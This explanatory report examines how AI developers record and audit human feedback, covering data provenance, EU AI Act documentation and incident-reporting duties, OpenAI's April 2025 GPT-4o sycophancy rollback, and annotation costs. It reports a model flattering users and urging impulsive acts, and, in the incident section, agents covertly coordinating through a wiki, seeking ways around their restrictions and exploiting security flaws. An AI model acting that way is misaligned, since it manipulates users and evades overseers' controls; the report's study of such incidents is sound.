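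Merging feedback datasets makes it harder to trace a model's habits to their source. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on about 1.4 million of its own comparisons mixed with public data from Anthropic, OpenAI, Reddit and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena and less likely in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. If the merged file doesn't record where each comparison came from, an auditor can't tell whether the model learned a habit from paid annotators following written guidelines or from Reddit users voting for answers that amused them.

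Processing can also introduce errors. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. When they corrected the ratings, the preferred answer changed in nearly half of all examples.

Reward models are usually tested by how often they pick the same answer as the annotators. This accuracy is a poor way to catch such errors, and a developer who relies on it alone could miss a serious fault in the records. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Even with 30% reversed, accuracy stayed above 61%, although the average gap in score between good and bad answers fell by more than half. Errors in close comparisons did far more damage than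 the same number of errors in clear ones.

An auditor could still trace a record through all this if every record kept its identifier and the developer logged each filter, relabeling, weight and merge. But the log would show only that R-117's comparison was in the training data for run 12, not whether it changed the chatbot's advice, because a reward model blends the influence of thousands of records. To find out, the developer would have to retrain without the records in question and compare the results, much as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed 1,000 labels. This is feasible for a group of records, but the effect of a single record would usually be too small to detect.

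### What developers disclose

Outside auditors rarely get as far as these problems. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, covering releases up to August 2025. The questions included how developers chose and trained annotators, how they filtered the data, and how they used it.

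The best information came from early papers by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and later documents disclosed much less. Only OpenAI published its full annotation guidelines, which were for InstructGPT. Only Anthropic released preference data from one of the model families, about 160,000 comparisons. Gemma's documents left six of the ten questions unanswered, including who the annotators were, how many comparisons Google collected and whether it filtered them. The most recent documents in the study mostly don't explain how developers use human feedback or whether they still use it.

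Chalkidis suggests several explanations besides commercial secrecy. Developers now write more about reasoning and other new abilities, they may have changed little in how they collect feedback, and they increasingly train on model-generated data. The study is a working paper by one author, who also graded the quality of the disclosures. A developer that publishes little documentation may still have complete internal records that it would show to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

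Academic researchers have fewer commercial reasons for secrecy, but they also leave out a great deal. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers, from major language-processing conferences, in which people judged long-form text from AI systems. They looked for 20 details, such as the number of annotators, their pay and their level of agreement, and expected most papers to report about 15 or 16, since not every detail applies to every study. Only around half included the annotators' guidelines or justified the qualities they measured. According to an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, more than half didn't report whether annotators agreed, and fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements.

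These figures are probably generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for even slight information on a point. Their coding was only moderately reliable, with a kappa of 0.51 on the yes-or-no questions in a test on five papers. The papers they reviewed describe evaluations of systems, not the feedback that trained them, so they indicate researchers' reporting habits more than the state of developers' files.

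The *Hindustan Times* article gives auditors reason to ask whether annotators judged the answers independently or saw a model's suggestion first. Of the four records in the table at the start of this section, only the instruction version could show this, and only if it described what annotators saw on screen. Public datasets such as OpenAI's CoVal, which keeps each participant's ratings and criteria, show that developers can release much richer records.

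### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to document their training data, whether or not they publish anything. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, these systems must use high-quality training data. *Article 10 Data and data governance* requires developers to manage, among other things, how they collect data, where it comes from, and how they annotate, label, clean and combine it.

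Article 11 requires technical documentation for the same systems, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. As adopted in 2024, the list includes the provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and the labelling procedures. These provisions don't explicitly require a linked record of each judgment, so a developer could satisfy them with a good description of the process. An auditor might then learn how the developer instructed annotators in general but be unable to find R-117's comparison.

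None of these duties applies yet, because amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them. Humans in the Loop's *EU AI Act training data*, a guide for teams that prepare such data, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

A general chatbot that gives advice about rice would probably not count as high-risk. The model behind it is more likely to fall under Article 53, which covers general-purpose models and has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Annex XI requires developers to document the type and provenance of the training data, how they selected and filtered it, and what they designed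 the model to optimise for. Unlike Annex IV, it doesn't explicitly mention labelling procedures. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty but still require the summary.

Article 12, which also covers only high-risk systems, requires that they be able to log events automatically while they operate, so that people can monitor them and trace risks. If the rice chatbot were subject to this article, its logs might help an investigator establish when it gave the ten-day advice. They would contain nothing about the annotators who had compared rice answers months earlier, because the duty to log covers the system's operation, not its training.

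## Forms and written observations in the review of finished systems

A reviewer of a finished chatbot can ask it a fixed set of questions and score the replies, or count users' ratings. The reviewer can also use the chatbot for an afternoon and write down what seems wrong, or read reports from people its answers have harmed.

A scored test gives a failure rate that a developer can compare between versions, but it covers only the faults that its questions provoke. Suppose the rice chatbot gives a dangerous storage time in one food conversation out of 500. A reviewer who asks 200 such questions has a 33% chance (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰) of seeing the fault. Among thousands of users, someone will almost certainly see it. Whether the developer can then fix it depends on whether that user has somewhere to report it and on what the report contains.

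### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI had to weigh good scores for an update to GPT-4o against testers' unease about it. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in one model. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers, and the model's behavior depended on their relative weights.

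OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The votes probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

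An invented example shows how this can happen. A user says he has always eaten week-old rice and asks whether that is fine. One answer warns him and the other praises his instincts. The main signal scores the warning 0.7 and the praise 0.4, while the signal based on votes scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the warning leads by

$$[0.7(1-w)+0.5w]-[0.4(1-w)+0.9w]=0.3-0.7w$$

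When the votes have a weight of 0.2, the warning leads the praise by 0.16. Once that weight passes about 0.43, training favors the praise. Several small changes could therefore look harmless when tested separately but reverse the order when combined.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Its experts also spent time talking to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". It then ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their votes, preferences and usage with those of other users.

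The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no launch test measured it. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to release it.

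The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model, which was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

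In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It didn't mention the testers. In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed the testers' remarks and described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The warning sounds much clearer in a later *New York Times* investigation. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

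This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody flagged sycophancy, unless the team gave its warning outside the formal testing. If the testers wrote only that the model felt off, a better form might have helped them identify the fault. But if they named sycophancy and managers overruled them, no form would have helped without a rule about how much their opinion counted. Both accounts agree that the user metrics prevailed.

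Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails in March, before the April update, from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The update therefore can't explain the whole problem.

### How much a vague remark should count

Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on OpenAI's second account the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automatic tests and A/B results over the vibe checks, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioral fault, and some tester feels uneasy before 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. In 100 updates, testers would raise concerns about 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of the concerns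 would be justified, so a company that let every uneasy tester stop a launch would hold back many good updates. OpenAI hasn't published the real figures, and five updates would be too few to estimate them.

But the A/B results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because users' votes were both a reward in training and one of the measures of success in the test. A model trained to earn thumbs-up votes should get more of them whether or not its answers are better, just as models trained on rubrics scored higher on those rubrics while their answers deteriorated. Training had at least not directly optimized for the testers' impressions.

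A sensible response to "it feels off" is to find out why. A reviewer could write 100 messages in which the user is wrong about something and count how often the old and new versions agree with the user. If the old version agreed 10 times and the new one 30 times, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. Even this small test could have given managers a number to compare with the A/B results. But it would have worked only if someone had guessed that the problem was agreement.

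After the rollback, OpenAI said it would formally treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. These commitments give testers' concerns a formal place in the launch decision, but they don't specify how many testers must object, what they must write, or who may overrule them.

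OpenAI has since reported results on sycophancy, the fault it had failed to measure. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. The essay describes the improvement as welcome but raises the concern that developers who train away obvious flattery may be left with a subtler kind that users don't notice. A test for obvious flattery would probably miss the subtler kind too.

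OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, introduced further test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and used language models to grade the answers. In April, OpenAI's researchers had been studying emotional reliance, but launch testing did not yet cover it. The addendum accompanied an update that OpenAI developed with more than 170 mental health experts. By the company's own measure, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. These figures come from structured tests, so they don't show how much a tester's unexplained unease would count today.

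### Reporting a flaw from outside

Outsiders who find a fault in an AI system have usually had to send an email or post about it online. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, adapted from the way security researchers report software vulnerabilities.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Reporter ID and report ID | A real name or pseudonym, and a number that later reports can cite |
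| System versions and session ID | The exact system and conversation, so that the developer can find them |
| Report time and flaw time | When the person filed the report and when the flaw appeared |
| Report status | How far the developer has got in dealing with it |
| Context | Other software or hardware involved |
| Flaw description | What happened, how the reporter found it and how to reproduce it |
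| Policy violation | The published policy or reasonable expectation that the behavior breaches |
| Developer and system tags | Labels for sending the report to the right people |
| Severity and prevalence | Estimates of how bad the consequences could be and how often the flaw occurs |
| Impacts and affected groups | The kinds of harm and who might suffer them |
| Risk source | What the reporter thinks gives rise to the flaw |
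| Bounty eligibility | Whether the report might qualify for a reward |

Further fields depend on the type of flaw. If someone has already suffered harm, the reporter adds when and where it happened and a narrative of the event. For a security vulnerability, the reporter provides a working demonstration. For a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone yet, the reporter provides examples, the material needed to repeat the test, and a statistical argument that the problem is real.

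A user who had received the ten-day rice answer could easily fill in the description and the time. The session ID would let the developer find the conversation, making the report far more useful than a thumbs-down with a complaint. But one user can't estimate prevalence from one conversation, and is unlikely to know the risk source. An empty field would be more informative than a guess, especially if the developer uses these fields to decide which reports to read first.

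The paper also proposes legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a center that would pass reports to every affected company, since several models may share a flaw. It doesn't test whether developers fix more flaws, or fix them sooner, when reports arrive in this form.

### Forms for incidents

Governments and international bodies have designed similar forms for events in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the form developed at the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 to fill important gaps.

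Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The title and description are open text, while severity and harm type are chosen from lists, a format Perset and colleagues favor for consistency and comparison. The optional fields include the date, the country, the steps to reproduce the incident, and the name and version of the system. A report can therefore meet every requirement without identifying the system it concerns, and some reports will be hard to link to a particular system. Making the name and version optional still makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a bystander may not know which model was involved.

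The European Union has separate forms for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. In September 2025, the European Commission published a draft of the form for high-risk systems and said it sought to align its approach with the OECD's (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). At the time, the Commission expected the reporting duty to begin in August 2026, but the EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

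The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is mostly structured. The provider selects one of five report types, from initial to final, and classifies the incident under headings such as death, harm to health, or infringement of fundamental rights. Other fields hold the dates of the incident and its detection, the software version, and the serial and batch numbers, which suit physical machines better than chatbots. In one large box, the provider describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. Later sections have boxes for the provider's investigation and conclusions about root causes. The form has no separate field for the input or output involved, so a provider could describe a harmful answer without quoting it.

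The form for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It applies to models that the law classes as posing systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists the nine items that a provider must report as far as it knows them:

- the start and end dates
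- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- the provider's response
- any recommendations to the authorities
- a root-cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs used
- any related patterns found in monitoring, such as near misses

The first seven belong in the initial report, which is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. Because the root-cause analysis includes inputs and outputs, the final report should be easier to link to the model's behavior than a report on the high-risk form. Unlike the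 high-risk form, however, this one has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal had expected to find.

These details come from a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show they comply with the law. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies that sign the code must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders clear ways to report them.

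### One incident in fields and in words

An incident from 2026 shows how each part of such a form is useful. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports on an investigation by four researchers into DseWiki, a German site that software developers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a private noticeboard. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. OpenAI's report to the Commission isn't public, so the entries below are only one way to fill in some of the OECD fields.

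| OECD field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Date of first known occurrence | 11 May 2026 |
| Country | Germany |
| Severity | Incident |
| Harm type | Economic or property |
| Interaction of multiple AI systems | Yes |
| Maximum autonomy | High (no human in the loop) |
| Quantification of harm | Other: 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages |

A regulator who wanted to know whether groups of agents were causing trouble elsewhere could search for reports with the same entries for interaction and autonomy. The search might also find the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe how agents built on two OpenAI models carried out the attack during an internal test. A keyword search might miss the connection because a Spanish account, such as ABC Color's, would call the noticeboard a "tablón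 de anuncios".

The box for interaction between systems would be ticked both for the DseWiki agents and for two companies' trading programs that reacted to each other's prices. Only the narrative records that the DseWiki agents stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left clues for later agents. Some also looked for ways around their own restrictions and tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Isolating agents that run at the same time would not be enough to prevent a recurrence, because later agents could pick up what earlier ones had left behind, and an engineer could not learn this from any combination of the boxes.

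The severity rating also depends on a judgment that the rating itself doesn't show. Another person might have classed the same events as a serious incident, or as a hazard if they thought the edits did no real damage. If the regulator keeps the narrative, someone can review the rating later.

### Reports that never arrive

A regulator can search only the reports it receives. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report on the DseWiki incident, but a spokesperson wouldn't say when. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note that OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. They argue that the law required a report in that case but might not require one in future cases.

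According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* also describes the criteria for a serious incident as partly unspecified. Until the criteria are clearer, a rise in reports could mean models are causing more harm or companies are reading the rules more cautiously.

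Follow-up questions can sometimes fill the gaps in a written account. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channels that the AI Office opened when enforcement began in August 2026. Members of the public have to identify themselves and describe what happened, and they can't use the complaints tool for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Employees and contractors of AI companies can report anonymously through a secure inbox, where officials can ask them for more detail. A short or confused first account is therefore much less of a problem there than in a form that the sender can submit only once.

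### What radiology and aviation add

No published trial seems to have compared structured and free-form reports on the same AI incidents, so the nearest measured evidence comes from other fields. Radiologists have long argued about whether to describe scans in free text or fill in a template. *Structured Reporting of Multiphasic CT for Pancreatic Cancer* (Brook et al., 2015) compared 48 structured reports with 72 free-text ones, checking each for 12 features that surgeons need to plan an operation. On average, the structured reports covered between ten and eleven features, and the free-text reports covered a little over seven.

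The template prompted radiologists for the kind of information the researchers then counted, so the result shows that people leave out less when a form prompts them, but not whether they would notice something the form omits. The reports in the two groups also came from different patients, and the researchers did not assign the formats at random.

*Cohort Study of Structured Reporting Compared with Conventional Dictation* (Johnson et al., 2009) found the opposite with a less flexible system. Trainee radiologists first reported on a set of brain scans by ordinary dictation. Months later, one group reported on the same scans using structured software, while a control group dictated again. Accuracy and completeness both fell in the group that used the software. The trainees complained that it was slow and restricted what they could say. They were new to the software, and the study tested only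 one product, so the result is a warning about badly designed forms more than about structure itself.

A form probably helps AI reviewers in the same way when they already know what to record, such as the version, the date and the exact prompt. Radiology offers less guidance on faults like GPT-4o's flattery, because a radiologist examining a pancreas has an established list of what to check, while OpenAI's testers faced a problem that their launch tests didn't cover.

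Aviation safety reports combine form fields with written accounts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats near misses, reporter anonymity and learning from reports as central design questions. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, deals with all three. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others enter details such as the aircraft type, altitude, weather and phase of flight, then describe in their own words how the problem arose and what they did about it. Analysts read the reports, add their own codes, and sometimes call the reporter for more information before removing identifying details. Researchers can search the public database by code and then read the narratives.

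The system has collected well over a million reports, so combining codes and narratives works on a large scale. But NASA has never compared it with a version that has only codes or only narratives, so its long use doesn't show how much each part contributes. NASA also warns that its figures can't establish how often a type of event occurs, because people choose whether to report. The same caution applies to user complaints about chatbots, and to the EU's reports as long as companies decide what counts as serious.

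Pilots and controllers also share a technical vocabulary and know what a normal flight looks like. Someone who asks a chatbot about leftovers may not realize the answer is wrong, and if they don't report it, an analyst has no one to call back. But AI developers have one advantage over airlines. If a report identifies the session and the developer has kept that version of the model, an engineer can rerun the same question a thousand times and measure how often the model recommends ten days.

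## What auditable feedback costs

Developers who want their feedback records to be useful to an auditor pay for structure, linkage and, if they ask for them, written reasons. The cost of structure covers writing the criteria, training annotators and paying them to fill in the fields. The cost of linkage covers assigning identifiers, keeping old versions, storing the records and controlling who can read them. Published budgets rarely separate these costs.

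Criteria are expensive when experts write them. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, each rubric would cost about $29.50. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each, but these may contain no human judgment. Checking adds to the cost. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's HealthBench, paid physicians about 11,000 yen per case for a planned 30 minutes of writing and two 15-minute reviews. Commercial AI companies often ask for more than a rubric. According to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI to do their old jobs, workers on one project wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria, which took several hours per task.

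Nobody seems to have published a comparable price for linkage. Storage is cheap. If a prompt, two answers and a comment take 10 kilobytes, a million records fit into 10 gigabytes. Keeping old models takes more room, since one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The main expense is probably staff time, because someone has to carry the identifiers through every filter and merge, save each version of the instructions and decide who gets access. Much of that work costs about the same for 10,000 records as for a million, whereas annotation costs rise with every judgment.

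Linkage is also much harder to add later. *JHealthBench-L* could not report the cost of its early trial runs because it had no records of the model calls.

### Comparing every pair or scoring every answer

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 per rubric score, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ranking $n$ answers by comparing every pair takes

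$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, while a rubric requires only $n$ scores.

| Answers | Pairs | Time to compare every pair | Time to score every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.8 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 11.5 minutes | 18.9 minutes |
| 6 | 15 | 28.8 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| 10 | 45 | 86.4 minutes | 47.3 minutes |

The two forms take about the same time for six answers, not counting the time to write the rubric. If writing it takes 17.7 minutes, as it did for the clinicians, scoring saves time only when there are nine or more answers.

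A developer can also have annotators compare only some of the pairs. If each of ten answers appears in four comparisons, annotators make 20 comparisons in 38.4 minutes, which is less time than the rubric takes. The Bradley-Terry model can still place all ten answers on one scale, provided the comparisons link them all, directly or through other answers, but the scores will be less precise than if every pair were compared. At four comparisons per answer, this design takes less time than a rubric for any number of answers.

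These medians come from one study, and medians are a poor basis for a budget because slow judgments add a lot to the total. At the median times, the 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons would have taken about 170 hours. The lawyers spent about 242 hours, even after Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records of more than 30 minutes, the longest of which exceeded two days. The researchers suggest that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers used shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer.

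Other studies report longer times. Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, averaged about three minutes per comparison. The physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) took about 30 minutes to judge two answers and check them against detailed criteria.

Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at $48,500. They use an hourly rate of $1,000 for lawyers from partner firms and $125 for those recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company. The total implies about 21 hours at the higher rate and 221 at the lower one, so less than a tenth of the time accounts for 43% of the value. Many of the lawyers' contributions were unpaid, so the $48,500 is not what the study cost.

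### What annotators charge

Market rates vary just as widely. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, while Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, pays an average of $111. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, which draws on a *New York Times* report, puts Mercor's average at about $105 and its rate for some general tasks at about $50.

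Some specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, and Al Bayan mentions up to $1,000 for partners in venture capital firms. But a specialist's field is a poor guide to their pay. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared platforms' median advertised rates for US residents, which ranged from $24 to $300 for law, medicine and finance.

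Workers don't always receive the advertised rate. Dagens PS describes a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least 26 euros an hour, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as 3 euros. Developers also pay more than annotators receive. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. These figures suggest that its clients pay roughly a third more than the experts earn.

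The next table applies three of these hourly rates to the median times from *JudgmentBench*. The last column adds the 21 seconds it takes, at 40 words a minute, to type R-117's 14-word rationale about the rice.

| Hourly rate | Comparison | Rubric score | Typing a 14-word reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | $0.99 | $2.44 | $0.18 |
| $111 | $3.55 | $8.75 | $0.65 |
| $400 | $12.80 | $31.53 | $2.33 |

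Typing the reason adds about 18% to the cost of a comparison. The true cost could be higher, because annotators also need time to decide what to write. It could also be lower, if asking for a reason improves their judgments enough that the developer needs fewer annotators.

### Does asking for a reason pay for itself?

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers rated how relevant web pages were to search queries. In one version they gave only a rating, and in another they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers collected five judgments per version on each of 700 pages, paying five cents per judgment. They checked the ratings against official ones from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search systems.

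| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Accuracy rose even though the excerpts were not used to calculate these figures. McDonnell and colleagues think asking for excerpts made people reflect and discouraged cheating, because inventing a plausible excerpt is about as much work as doing the task. Ratings from three workers who supplied excerpts were nearly 90% accurate and cost 15 cents in total, while five ratings without excerpts cost 25 cents and were less accurate.

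The small difference in time applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They made up 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgments. Even they were much slower at first, and they took longer to speed up when they had to find an excerpt.

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, checked whether the gain came from having more experienced workers. They could examine only 43% of the judgments because they had lost some of the data, which shows why linkage needs lasting storage. In that subset, asking for an excerpt raised accuracy from 61.5% to 74.7% among less experienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, so experience doesn't explain the improvement. Equal pay might explain some of it, for example if careless workers avoided the version that looked like more work for the same money.

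Giving reasons added more time in an earlier study. Omar Zaidan and colleagues found in 2007 that annotation took twice as long when annotators also marked the phrases that supported their judgment of a film review. The annotators, a researcher and two students, had to mark several phrases per review.

An excerpt is also more like a marked span than like a comment. Copying a sentence is easier than writing one, and no excerpt can show that something is missing from a page. Some workers who rated a page as not relevant entered "N/A", and others asked for a comment box.

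A third version of the task did include comments. A reviewer saw the first worker's rating and excerpt, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained the decision in their own words. Each review took an average of 26 seconds. Reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones, so one worker and one reviewer reached 85% accuracy, almost as high as five bare ratings. The excerpt probably saved the reviewers some reading, which may have offset the time they spent writing comments.

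In a pilot study, the researchers' workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official ratings, which had no recorded reasons. The researchers could not explain the disagreement and switched to another dataset. They thought that recorded reasons might have explained it.

No recent experiment seems to have repeated this test with chatbot answers and annotators' own reasons. The closest experiment is *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), in which people rated how plausible an answer was after reading a language model's reasons for or against it. Reasons against the answer lowered the average rating in 69% of cases on one set of questions and 33% on another. A developer could save annotators' time by having a model draft their reasons, but the draft might change the judgment it was supposed to explain.

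### The people in the records

Linked records can also expose the people who wrote the prompts. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. Cox saw internal documents and real prompts, and some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know a contractor may be analyzing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

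According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, reviewers summarize the user's goal, write a critique and rate several replies from 1 to 7. They also see a summary of the user's past chats, which can include personal context and location. These details may help them judge whether a reply suits the user, but they also make the user easier to identify.

Free-form feedback also creates a risk that numerical ratings don't, because annotators can repeat private details in their own words. A summary such as "a nurse in a small town asks whether leftover rice made her son ill" might identify the user even after the developer has deleted the conversation.

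The project also shows why an auditor would want more than the ratings. A reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, so a high rating for the rice answer might have nothing to do with its safety. To know this, the auditor would need the version of the guidelines that the reviewer followed.

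Removing usernames doesn't settle whether a company has met its legal duties in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must tell people before it transfers their data, even if the recipient can't identify them. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users about human review, OpenAI didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page.

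### When privacy removes the trail

Annotators need privacy as well. Most of the workers in ifeng's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. A code such as R-117 hides the annotator's identity from most readers, but somebody may still hold a list that connects codes to names. An auditor with the list can check R-117's qualifications or ask what a comment meant, but a leak could expose R-117 to the people the code was meant to guard against. If the developer destroys the list, the auditor can still see which judgments came from the same person, but can't question that person. If the developer removes the codes too, nobody can tell whether the same few annotators consistently disagree with the rest or the disagreement is random.

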